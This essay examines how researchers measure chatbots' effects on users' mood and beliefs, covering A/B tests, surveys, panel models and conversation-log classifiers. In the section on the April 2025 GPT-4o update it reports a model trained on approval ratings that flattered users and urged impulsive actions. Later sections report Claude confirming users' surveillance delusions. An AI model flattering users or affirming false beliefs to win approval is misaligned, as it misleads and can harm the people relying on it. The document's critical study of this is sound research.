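*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the best-known live study of emotion. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds, the main page of friends' posts. In one experiment, software hid some posts that contained positive words, and in the other it hid some that contained negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being hidden on any one viewing, depending on the user's ID number. Hiding posts also shortens a feed, so each experiment had its own control group, which lost a similar proportion of posts picked at random.

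The outcome was the percentage of positive and negative words in people's own posts, which a program counted using fixed word lists. About 155,000 people in each group posted at least once that week.

| Posts hidden | Words counted in people's own posts | Change (percentage points) | Reported effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 0.001 |
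| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | 0.02 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 0.008 |

People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. The average participant who posted wrote about 200 words that week, so writing a thousand would have taken five weeks.

The 0.001 in the table is probably a misprint. Kramer and colleagues report that this estimate was 2.71 standard errors from zero, which implies an effect of about 0.01 SD. With 155,000 people per group, the minimum detectable effect was also about 0.01 SD, so an effect of 0.001 SD would have been too small to detect reliably. The misprint matters a little because the paper argues that even 0.001 SD is not negligible at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

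A more basic objection is that the words people post may not reflect their mood. Someone whose feed has turned gloomy may hold off on sharing holiday photos without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues reply that scores from the word-counting program correlate with self-reported well-being. They also point out that hiding negative posts increased users' positive words, which copying alone can't explain. But a sense of what is fitting to post could produce both results, and a general correlation between words and well-being doesn't show that a change in feeling caused this change in words.

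The study also had data only from people who posted. When Facebook hid positive posts, people wrote about 3% fewer words. If some of them stopped posting altogether, those left in the two groups were no longer random samples of the same population, and the difference in their words could partly reflect who had stopped.

The mood people express in writing can differ from the mood they report. In the pilot trial *GenAI-DBT* (2026), 45 people practised mindfulness for 30 days with a website, a general chatbot or a specialized chatbot. People's writing became more positive with the specialized chatbot than with the general one, but their own ratings of how their mood had changed did not differ significantly. With about 15 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1 SD or more, so it may have missed a smaller difference in mood.

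Facebook did not ask the users for specific permission, and the journal's editor later raised this in Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*.

### AI search answers at the Washington Post

The Washington Post ran a newer live experiment on AI-written answers in its site search. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), Lee, Lee and colleagues analysed the records of 37,561 readers. When someone first searched the site, software assigned them either to the usual list of articles (26,639 people) or to the same list with an AI answer above it (10,922). The experiment ran for 38 days and ended on 7 November 2024, the day the newspaper publicly announced the feature.

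Lee and colleagues found that AI search left readers with broader interests and more in common, the opposite of what some people fear. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often and consumed 69% more information on the most widely read topics. Their reading was also spread over more subjects, equivalent to 5.6 equally read topics per person instead of 4.6.

These results depend on counting every AI answer that appeared on the screen as information consumed, whether or not anyone read it. By that measure, widely read topics reached 55% of the AI group and 37% of the control group. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles people opened, the figure for the AI group was 35%, slightly below the control group's. Most of the increase therefore came from the AI answers. The first measure fairly reflects what the website delivered, but the experiment did not measure readers' mood or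 beliefs.

It is also unclear how well the assignment was randomized. The newspaper did not disclose its assignment code or the intended ratio between the groups, and the share of readers who got AI answers varied from day to day. The groups differed slightly before the first search. For example, readers in the AI group had visited the home page 0.097 SD less often, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.011 SD in groups this large. Lee and colleagues' results barely changed when they compared readers who arrived on the same day and adjusted for these earlier differences.

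An imbalance of that size hardly matters beside a 69% increase, but it could ruin a study of mood. If home-page visits correlated with mood at 0.2, the imbalance would create a false difference in mood of about 0.02 SD. Researchers can adjust for home-page visits because the website records them, but not for something it doesn't record, such as living alone.

Lee and colleagues could identify readers only by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Someone who cleared their cookies or switched devices counted as a new reader and might have received the other version, which would make the groups more alike. Chatbots that require people to log in largely avoid this problem, although a person with separate work and home accounts can still be in both groups.

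### What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI's GPT-4o update passed its live test but lasted only a few days after release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many candidate versions, and OpenAI tested a handful on users. A version that staff called HH was the clear winner, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH was too eager to flatter people and prolong conversations. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results were good. Users soon complained, and on Sunday night the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the update had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

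The test may well have been correct that people liked HH better and used it more during the test. But neither outcome could distinguish a chatbot that helps people from one that flatters them, since both bring users back. A man who hears every night that his business plan is brilliant gives a thumbs-up and returns the next day. If he spends his savings on the plan, the harm comes months later and the test doesn't record it.

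The training made this worse. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used to train the update, and believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. It then judged the finished model partly by the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if it does so by flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback.

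A survey of mood or belief would have been a better outcome, but it would have needed a much bigger test. If OpenAI had tried HH on 10,000 people and 5% had answered a survey, comparing those 500 replies with 500 from a control group would have given a minimum detectable effect of about 0.18 SD. A small test can show within days that people are returning more often, while an effect on their well-being remains far too small to detect. Independent raters could have checked for flattery more easily by reading a random sample of conversations from each version and marking how often the chatbot endorsed a bad idea.

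OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which staff called GG. But GG was one of the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described as too sycophantic. Even a perfect survey comparing HH with GG would therefore have measured only the harm from the flattery that HH added. To measure the rest, OpenAI would have needed a holdout on a version from before March.

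OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over concerns about a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

### No published rollout with mood or belief as the outcome

No maker of a major chatbot appears to have published results from a randomized rollout in its live product that measured users' mood or beliefs, though some may have run such tests privately. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot behaviour, notes that there is little public information about chatbots' effects at scale apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, which outsiders have to take at face value.

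None of the published company studies combines random assignment, ordinary use of a live product, and a measure of mood or belief. Phang and colleagues ran a pop-up survey inside ChatGPT and received 4,076 replies, but they compared heavy users of the voice feature with a random sample of voice users, not groups that OpenAI had assigned to different versions. Participants in the accompanying trial were randomly assigned, but they used accounts created for the study and had a daily task. In *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), Anthropic studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that well-being was generally more closely related to how people approached AI than to how much they used Claude. This finding is a correlation and is subject to self-selection. *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), a study by Bocconi University and OpenAI, randomized access to ChatGPT among more than 1,000 students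 but measured the quality of their work.

A randomized rollout could have settled at least one argument inside OpenAI. After the company's four-week trial with MIT, safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea made no progress for months. OpenAI could have shown the reminder to a random half of users whenever a session passed, say, three hours, then surveyed both halves a few weeks later about their sleep and mood.

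### A survey with 60,000 replies per group

A company that wanted to measure a new version's effect on loneliness could assign 1.2 million users to it and 1.2 million to the old one. After eight weeks it would send everyone the same short questionnaire. If 5% reply, each group supplies 60,000 answers, and the minimum detectable effect is

2.8 × √(2/60,000) ≈ 0.016 SD.

That is about half the 0.03 SD shift in the earlier example, and roughly an eighth of the smallest effect that the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues could detect. The questionnaire would cost the company very little.

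The weak point is that 95% of people don't answer the survey. If the same kinds of people ignore it in both groups, the comparison is still fair for those who answer. But the chatbot version a person uses can affect whether they answer. For example, a warmer chatbot might make lonely users more willing to answer a survey from the company behind it.

Suppose 5.1% reply in the group with the new version and 5.0% in the group with the old version. The first group has 61,200 replies, of which 1,200, or about 2%, come from people who would not have replied with the old version. If those people are 0.5 SD lonelier than the others who reply, they raise the group's average by 2% of 0.5, or about 0.01 SD. The new version would appear to make people lonelier even if it had no effect on anyone's loneliness.

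This false difference is 1.7 times the standard error, so the study would report a significant effect about 40% of the time instead of 5%. A larger sample makes the problem worse, because the standard error shrinks while the false difference stays the same. With ten times as many people, the study would almost always find an effect that did not exist.

The company would at least have a warning sign if reply rates differed. With 1.2 million people invited in each group, a gap of 0.1 percentage points is more than three standard errors from zero. But equal reply rates don't guarantee that the same kinds of people replied. The new version might encourage a thousand lonely people to answer and put off a thousand contented ones, leaving the reply rate unchanged.

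Lee bounds, the check that Fréget and colleagues registered for the French trial, show how much uncertainty even a small gap in response rates creates. Removing the loneliest 2% of replies from the group with the higher response rate lowers its average loneliness by about 0.05 SD, and removing the least lonely 2% raises it by the same amount. The bounds therefore extend 0.05 SD on either side of the estimate, about three times the effect the study was meant to detect. These are worst-case bounds, and good information about who replied would narrow them.

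It would be better to prevent the problem. The company could survey people before assigning versions and randomize only those who answered, since they are more likely to answer again and their first answers would provide baseline scores to adjust for. Emailing the later survey would reach people who had stopped using the chatbot, including any who left because of a bad version, while a pop-up inside the product would miss them. The company could also pay a random sample of non-repliers enough that most of them take part. If 2,000 of these people were as lonely on average as those who had replied, and differed little between the two versions, the main result would be easier to believe, but the sample would be too small to rule out a difference of 0.01 SD.

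### Spillover and the cost of assigning by region

An ordinary A/B test gives different versions to people in the same families, offices and groups of friends. If the new version makes its users irritable and they snap at colleagues, they lower the mood of people on both versions. This harm to colleagues cancels out when researchers compare the two groups' averages, so the test measures only the direct effect on the new version's own users. If the company releases the new version to everyone, the total effect will be larger than the test's estimate.

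The best evidence on the size of such spillover comes from a study of rainfall. In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (2014), Coviello, Sohn and colleagues used data from millions of Facebook users to show that rain in one city changed the emotional tone of posts there and of posts by friends in cities where it wasn't raining. Rain makes a useful natural experiment because users' friends can't influence it. For each person directly affected, the rain also changed the emotional expression of one to two others.

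If chatbot effects on mood spread in the same proportion, and those other people were affected just as strongly, a version that lowered its own users' mood by 0.01 SD would lower average mood by 0.02 to 0.03 SD once everyone had it. These are large assumptions, because the study measured the tone of Facebook posts, which people see directly, while a chatbot conversation is private and can affect a friend only through what the user later says or does.

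Assigning whole regions captures much of the spillover between people who meet face to face, but it costs precision. Take 200 regions, half on each version, with 500 survey replies from each. That makes 50,000 replies per group, which would give a minimum detectable effect of 0.018 SD if the company had assigned people individually. With an intraclass correlation of 0.01, the clustering factor is 1 + 499 × 0.01 = 5.99, and the minimum detectable effect becomes

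2.8 × √(2 × 5.99/50,000) ≈ 0.043 SD.

Even an unlimited number of replies from the same regions would only bring it down to 0.040 SD. With 500 replies per region, the company would need more than 700 regions on each version to match the individually randomized survey's 0.016 SD. Few countries have that many towns with little contact between them. Using each region's earlier survey results as a baseline would reduce the number of regions needed.

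The minimum detectable effect is about 2.4 times as large when a company randomizes regions instead of individuals. If the company only wants to know whether a version has any effect, randomizing regions is better only when spillover makes the total effect more than 2.4 times the direct effect. The weather study's figures imply a total effect two to three times the direct one, so neither design is clearly better for this purpose. A company that wants to measure the total effect has more reason to accept the loss of precision, because a test that randomizes individuals can't measure it, however many people take part.

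Assigning versions by region does not contain all of the spillover either. The friends in the study by Coviello and colleagues lived in other cities, so some of a version's effects would reach the comparison regions through social media and phone calls, making the regions look more alike than they should.

Regional assignment allows researchers to include people who never use the chatbot. An outside polling firm could survey a random sample of residents, and would only need to know where each person lives. The survey would measure the shift among all adults, including non-users affected by a user's mood, such as a colleague. If only 30% of adults used the chatbot and there were no spillover to non-users, a study of 200 regions could reliably detect that shift only if the effect on users was at least 0.14 SD.

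## Panel surveys

Few researchers can control which version of a chatbot people get, but anyone with a modest budget can ask people how much they use chatbots and how they feel. The choice of respondents affects what researchers can learn about change from the answers.

A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly, so it can show whose loneliness changed and whether their chatbot use changed first. A one-off survey can show that daily chatbot users are more depressed than non-users, but not whether either group has changed. Repeated surveys of fresh samples avoid dropout and can show that average loneliness in a country rose between 2025 and 2026, but not who became lonelier or whether those people had started using chatbots. Panel surveys don't randomize chatbot use, so self-selection, reverse causation and common shocks could still explain their findings.

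### Depression and daily use in a one-off survey

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey that 20,847 people completed in April and May 2025. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire and said how often they used AI. About 10% used it at least daily, and 54% had never used it.

After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher on the PHQ-9 than people who never used it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.62), and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Scores had an SD of 6.7, so the differences are 0.16 and 0.13 SD. Daily users also had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression.

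If AI caused the whole difference, the average score among all adults would be about 0.10 points (0.015 SD) higher, because only a tenth of adults are daily users. This estimate leaves out any effect on people who use AI less often. The 30% increase in the odds therefore corresponds to half the 0.03 SD shift in the earlier examples.

A small amount of reverse causation could also produce these data. Of the participants with at least moderate depression, 12.5% used AI daily, compared with 9.5% of everyone else. Depression would account for this difference if it led three more in every hundred people who have it to use AI daily, perhaps because they are awake at night or off work. Perlis and colleagues say that their results fit this explanation equally well, and that existing psychiatric conditions or other unmeasured factors could also be responsible.

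Participants had volunteered for online surveys, which adds some uncertainty. The researchers weighted the answers to match the US population on characteristics such as age and education, but people who answer surveys online may still use AI differently from others.

Why people use AI may matter more than how often they use it. Perlis and colleagues linked depression to personal use of AI but not to use for work or school. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, found no link between overall frequency of use and depressive symptoms. Students who used AI to search for information or translate had slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing, programming or companionship had slightly more. The link was a little stronger for writing (0.060) than for companionship (0.039). Chatbot use may not be the cause of either association, since a student who has fallen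 behind on essays, for example, may both feel low and want help with writing.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Intensive users reported higher well-being than light users. But among people who used it equally intensively, those who used it mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than those who used it mainly for other purposes. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use it for companionship, which suggests that at least some companionship users were unhappy before they started using it.

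Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) quotes Diyi Yang, whose lab did the research, as saying that many people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. The survey can't show this, because the researchers measured each person's well-being only once.

### What people think chatbots do

Some polls ask people directly about the effects of chatbots. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. In the survey, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% said they do more to help, and 27% weren't sure. Among adults under 30, 49% said chatbots do more to hurt.

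People are more positive about how chatbots affect their own loneliness. Verasight surveyed 496 US adults for *For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness* (2026). 10% said that chatbots had made them less lonely, 5% said lonelier, 45% reported no change, and 40% had never used a chatbot. Twice as many people therefore reported a benefit as a harm, the reverse of the ratio when Americans were asked whether chatbots help or hurt lonely people. Part of the difference may be that Verasight asked respondents about themselves, and many of them probably use chatbots only for things like recipes.

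Neither poll measures chatbots' effect. To answer Verasight's question correctly, people would have to know how lonely they would be if they had never used a chatbot. A woman who feels better after each chatbot conversation, but has gradually stopped phoning her sister, might answer "slightly better" and be wrong. Pew's question is even further from measuring an effect, because many respondents must have based their answers on news stories or guesswork. It is a good measure of what the public believes about chatbots, which is worth tracking for its own sake.

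### How small a change two surveys can detect

Suppose Pew asked its question again a year later, with another 3,488 people. Pollsters give more weight to answers from groups that are under-represented in the sample, which makes the results less precise. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance. With a design effect of 1.5, 3,488 answers are worth about 2,325 unweighted ones. If opinion is evenly divided, the minimum detectable effect is

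2.8 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 2,325) ≈ 0.041,

or about 4 percentage points. In the United States, that is roughly 10 million adults changing their answer. This is the best case, because any change in the wording of the question or the way Pew recruits people would add error that the formula ignores.

For a loneliness scale, the same two surveys could detect a change as small as 0.08 SD. Detecting a change of 0.03 SD would take about 26,000 people in each survey. A panel is more precise because each person's first score serves as a baseline. If the same 3,488 people answered both times, with the retest correlation of 0.73 quoted earlier, the minimum detectable change would be about 0.04 SD, though any measured change would still include the effects of common shocks.

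### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

The main panel study of chatbots and loneliness is Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes its design. Folk and Dunn surveyed adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year, and 2,149 people answered at least one survey. Participants reported how often they had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, for example for conversation or advice on life decisions. They also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they had felt and a broader set of questions about social connection. In any one survey, 26% to 30% reported some social use.

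People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots in the next, four months later, and those who reported more social use tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. With the broader measure, low social connection predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict lower connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests an explanation for the difference: social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbots are less likely to change it than to change a feeling of isolation. That is plausible, but a significant result on one measure and a non-significant result on another don't prove that the effects differ. The analysis was also exploratory, and Folk and Dunn caution against strong conclusions.

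Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size, and warned against calling the pattern a spiral. Two small effects reinforce each other only very weakly. If a 1 SD rise in either loneliness or chatbot use leads to a 0.05 SD rise in the other by the next survey, a 1 SD rise in loneliness adds 0.0025 SD to loneliness two surveys later through chatbot use.

### The cross-lagged model

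Researchers often analyse panels like this with a cross-lagged panel model. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, cites a review of 270 studies of two-way relationships, more than 90% of which used it. Write L(t) for a person's loneliness at survey t and U(t) for their chatbot use. The model consists of two equations:

L(t) = a + b × L(t−1) + c × U(t−1) + error

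U(t) = d + f × U(t−1) + g × L(t−1) + error.

The coefficient c measures how current loneliness varies with earlier chatbot use among people who were equally lonely at the last survey. If c is positive, the heavier users are lonelier now. The coefficient g measures how later chatbot use varies with earlier loneliness among people who had used chatbots equally heavily.

Adjusting for one earlier loneliness score doesn't make people comparable. Two students might both score 45 on the loneliness scale in October, though one is usually at 55 and has had a good month, while the other is usually at 35 and has had a bad one. By February, both will probably have moved back towards their usual levels. If people who are usually lonely also tend to use chatbots more, the first student is likely to be the heavier user, and the estimated effect of chatbot use will include a difference in loneliness that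 was there all along.

The random-intercept version of the model tries to remove these lasting differences. It splits each score into the average for that survey, a stable personal level and a temporary deviation:

L(t) = average at survey t + P + l(t)

U(t) = average at survey t + Q + u(t).

P and Q are how far the person's usual loneliness and usual chatbot use are from the average. The lagged equations then apply only to the deviations:

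l(t) = b × l(t−1) + c × u(t−1) + error

u(t) = f × u(t−1) + g × l(t−1) + error.

Now c measures how much lonelier than usual people are after a period when they used chatbots more than usual.

Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derived an exact formula for the gap between the two models. Let F be the matrix of true coefficients b, c, f and g, Ω the variances and covariance of the stable levels, and K those of the temporary deviations. If the random-intercept model is correct, the ordinary model's coefficients differ from the true ones by

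(I − F) Ω (Ω + K)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix.

Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness and loneliness has no effect on chatbot use, so c and g are both zero. Suppose also that half the variation in each is stable, the stable levels correlate at 0.3, and the temporary deviations are unrelated to each other. If 30% of each deviation carries over to the next survey, the formula gives false coefficients of about 0.054 SD in both directions. In a panel of 2,000 people, each would be about three standard errors from zero. Researchers using the ordinary model would probably conclude that loneliness and chatbot use each increase the other.

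Removing stable differences between people takes at least three surveys, because with only two, researchers can't distinguish a permanent difference from one that is slowly fading. Folk and Dunn had four surveys, but 39% of the studies in the review that Usami cites had only two.

The ordinary model can also make a chatbot look helpful. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* applied a cross-lagged model to three surveys. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were slightly less lonely in the third, by about 0.9 points on an eight-item loneliness scale for each SD of perceived support. But some students may generally feel supported by whoever or whatever they talk to, and this tendency may also make them feel less lonely. This result and Folk and Dunn's could both be right, because this study measured how supported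 students felt, while Folk and Dunn measured how often people used chatbots.

The random-intercept model can detect only the effects of changes in use, which is a drawback for measuring aggregate shifts. If a man talked to a companion app every night before the first survey and throughout the panel, and it kept him lonelier the whole time, the model would include the harm in his usual loneliness. In Folk and Dunn's panel, average social use did not change significantly over the year, so any effect of steady use would be hard to see.

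### Why a breakup can mislead both models

A random intercept removes only stable differences between people, so a breakup can still bias the estimate, as it could bias the comparison of heavy and light users in the trial by MIT and OpenAI. If a woman turns to a chatbot soon after a breakup and loses touch with shared friends only later, her chatbot use rises before her loneliness does. In both models, her data then count as evidence that chatbots cause loneliness.

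Even a few such people can create a false effect. Suppose 5% of a panel go through a breakup between two surveys. The breakup raises their chatbot use by 1 SD at the next survey, and raises their loneliness at the survey after that by 1 SD more than their earlier loneliness would predict. This alone creates a coefficient of about 0.05 SD, even if chatbots have no effect. *Questionable prospective effect of perfectionism on depression* therefore warns that the random-intercept model can produce false findings similar to those of the ordinary one, and that it doesn't support strong causal conclusions.

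Researchers can measure such events and adjust for them. Folk and Dunn asked about breakups, new relationships, moving home and becoming a parent. People who had a breakup tended to feel less socially connected four months later, but they didn't use chatbots more, so breakups are unlikely to explain the results in this panel. A list of major events still misses gradual changes, such as worsening depression or a job that leaves less time for friends, and these could increase both loneliness and chatbot use.

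Surveys four months apart will mostly miss a chatbot's effect on loneliness if that effect lasts only a week. The long gap also leaves plenty of time for other events to change how lonely people feel.

### A second survey of Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used the chatbots more intensively in the first survey did not have significantly lower well-being in the second, after the researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and current use (−0.03, p = 0.51). The same was true of people who had used them for companionship or had confided in them.

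The study's subtitle nevertheless states that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction. This claim rests mainly on correlations within the second survey, where heavy chatbot users spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Chatbots may have displaced friends, or people who became depressed in the spring may have stopped seeing friends and talked to a chatbot instead. The researchers asked about time spent with people only in the second survey, so they couldn't check which changed first.

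Dropout makes the results harder to interpret. Only 37% of participants returned, mainly because 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. Other things being equal, a person whose well-being was 1 SD higher in the first survey had 27% lower odds of answering the second, and a person who used the chatbots 1 SD more intensively had 37% lower odds. Even if nobody's well-being had changed, the average for those who returned would have been nearly 0.2 SD below the original average for everyone, so comparing those two averages would have falsely suggested a decline.

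Zhang and colleagues followed the same people over time and used a Heckman correction, which estimates each person's chance of returning and adjusts the results for it. The correction is most reliable when it includes a variable that affects whether people return but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. The best predictor of returning was how many tasks a person had completed on Prolific. That may be a poor choice, since people who do hundreds of online tasks may also spend more time alone.

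Folk and Dunn's panel also lost participants, with 979 of 2,149 completing all four surveys. If participants who were getting lonelier were more likely to drop out, the panel would understate any harm.

### Misreported use and donated chats

All of these studies depend on people reporting their chatbot use accurately. Random errors in these reports weaken any association, as an unreliable loneliness scale does. If reported use correlates at 0.7 with actual use, a study needs about twice as many people to detect the same association. Errors that depend on mood are worse because they can create a false association. For example, people who feel low may remember more of their conversations than people in a good mood, which would make heavy use appear to go with low mood even if both groups had used the chatbot equally.

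People also give inconsistent accounts of why they use chatbots. In the first Character.AI study, only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their relationship with the chatbots in words such as "friend" or "romantic partner". A study that relied on the multiple-choice question would put many people with a companion in the comparison group, which would tend to hide any effect of companionship. For the follow-up, the researchers let people rate several purposes instead of choosing one. This is a better question, but it makes the two surveys harder to compare.

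Researchers can check such answers through data donation, in which participants download and share their chat histories. In the first Character.AI study, 237 of the 1,131 participants donated 4,664 chat sessions. People with a larger share of companionship conversations, as labelled by a language model, had lower well-being, so this link doesn't depend only on how people describe themselves. But the link between intensive use and higher well-being disappeared in this analysis (−0.08, 95% interval −0.27 to 0.12, compared with 0.27 in the main analysis). People willing to share private conversations with researchers may differ from those who aren't.

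Donated chats could be more useful in panels than in one-off surveys, because the messages are dated. Researchers could see whether a person's use increased in the week before their mood fell or the week after, instead of relying on what they remember about the past four months. The records would not show why use increased, and they would leave out any chatbot whose history the person didn't share.

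### The shrinking group of non-users

In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, 54% of US adults had never used AI. A year later, 40% of Verasight's respondents had never used a chatbot. The questions and samples differ, so the fall is approximate, but it complicates comparisons between users and non-users over time.

In a hypothetical country, nobody's loneliness changes. In the first year, 45% of adults use chatbots, and they average 40 on the 20-to-80 loneliness scale. Another 15%, who average 46, start using chatbots during the next year. The remaining 40%, who average 40, never use them.

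| Average loneliness | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 40.0 | 41.5 |
| Non-users | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| All adults | 40.9 | 40.9 |

Users appear to have become lonelier and non-users less lonely, a relative change of about three points. The whole change comes from lonelier people becoming users. Researchers who survey a new sample each year could easily mistake it for an effect of chatbots.

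In a panel, researchers can remove this error by keeping people in the groups they started in. But the longer the panel runs, the more alike the two groups become in their use of chatbots. Of every 55 original non-users, 15 now use chatbots, which makes the contrast between the groups about 27% smaller. People also stop using chatbots, as 108 of the 439 returning participants in the Character.AI follow-up had.

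## Conversation logs and other platform data

Companies that run chatbots store the conversations and record session lengths, return visits and thumbs-up ratings, so they can measure use without asking users how often they use the chatbot. These records cover millions of people, including many who ignore surveys, and don't depend on anyone's memory. But they rarely contain a direct report of how lonely someone is or what they believe, so researchers have to infer mood and belief from conversations that people had for other reasons.

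### How a company turns conversations into a rate

Anthropic does this with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. In the study that produced the 1-in-1,300 figure quoted earlier, Sharma and colleagues used it on 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated each remaining conversation from "none" to "severe" on several written scales. On the scale for reality distortion, leaving a wrong statistic uncorrected counts as mild, and confirming a user's delusion counts as severe. The rate is the number of severe ratings divided by the number of conversations sampled.

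To learn what the flagged conversations were about without reading them, the researchers had the model write a short description of each one. Software grouped similar descriptions, and the model summarized each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users, so that a summary is unlikely to identify anyone. A pattern that affects only a few people can therefore be missing from the summaries even though its conversations count towards the rate.

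This protection makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups wrote questions for the tool to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations each. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category without anyone noticing. Anthropic's own staff refine their questions over several weeks. The outside groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

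Researchers can check the labels against human judgment. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, and that the first screening step kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. But a "severe" rating for a conversation that a human called moderate still counts as within one level, so readers can't tell from the 95% figure how many of the severe ratings were right.

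### Emotional conversations on ChatGPT

Phang and colleagues ran 25 automatic yes-or-no classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Five checked for broad themes such as loneliness and dependence. The other 20 checked for specific signs, such as a user seeking comfort or the chatbot calling someone "honey". These ran only when a related broad classifier had returned a yes.

Researchers tracked heavy users of ChatGPT's voice feature. Each day they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, added any new ones to the group, and followed everyone in it for the rest of the study. About 6,000 of these people spoke mainly English. For most of the classifiers, the typical heavy user showed the sign it was built to detect in fewer than 1% of conversations, or never. The signs were common in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half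 of their conversations.

About 400 of these users had also answered the pop-up survey, so their answers could be used to check the classifiers. Those who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend had more conversations with signs of affection and requests for support. This suggests that the classifiers can detect an emotional relationship with the chatbot, but not that they can detect a change in someone's mood. The four-week trial with MIT provides slightly better evidence on mood, because participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signs in their conversations. But a classifier could identify lonely people well and still miss a small rise in everyone's loneliness.

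### Distorted beliefs on Claude

Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for reality distortion in 0.076% of conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in acute crisis. The problems were concentrated in personal subjects. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

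The chatbot mostly agreed with things users already suspected and seldom invented false beliefs. In one group of conversations, users thought that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were following them, and Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. This makes the effect on belief difficult to measure. Someone who goes from 70% to 95% sure that his neighbours are spying on him during a conversation might type almost the same messages as someone who was 95% sure from the start.

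In 0.048% of conversations, the classifier found evidence that a user had adopted a distorted belief. Some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and others had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of what they now believed. Sharma and colleagues consider this figure a likely lower bound, because many people who act on a false belief never come back to tell the chatbot. The classifier probably missed such cases, but it may also have counted people who already held the belief before using Claude, or flagged conversations by mistake, so the true number could be lower.

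In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, but this is expected because the classifier identified those cases partly by expressions of regret.

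The high ratings show that a company can't rely on ratings to reveal this kind of harm, as did the GPT-4o update. They don't prove that people prefer being misled, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more sceptical reply.

### Signs of crisis and emotional reliance

In October 2025, OpenAI published its own estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*.

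| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

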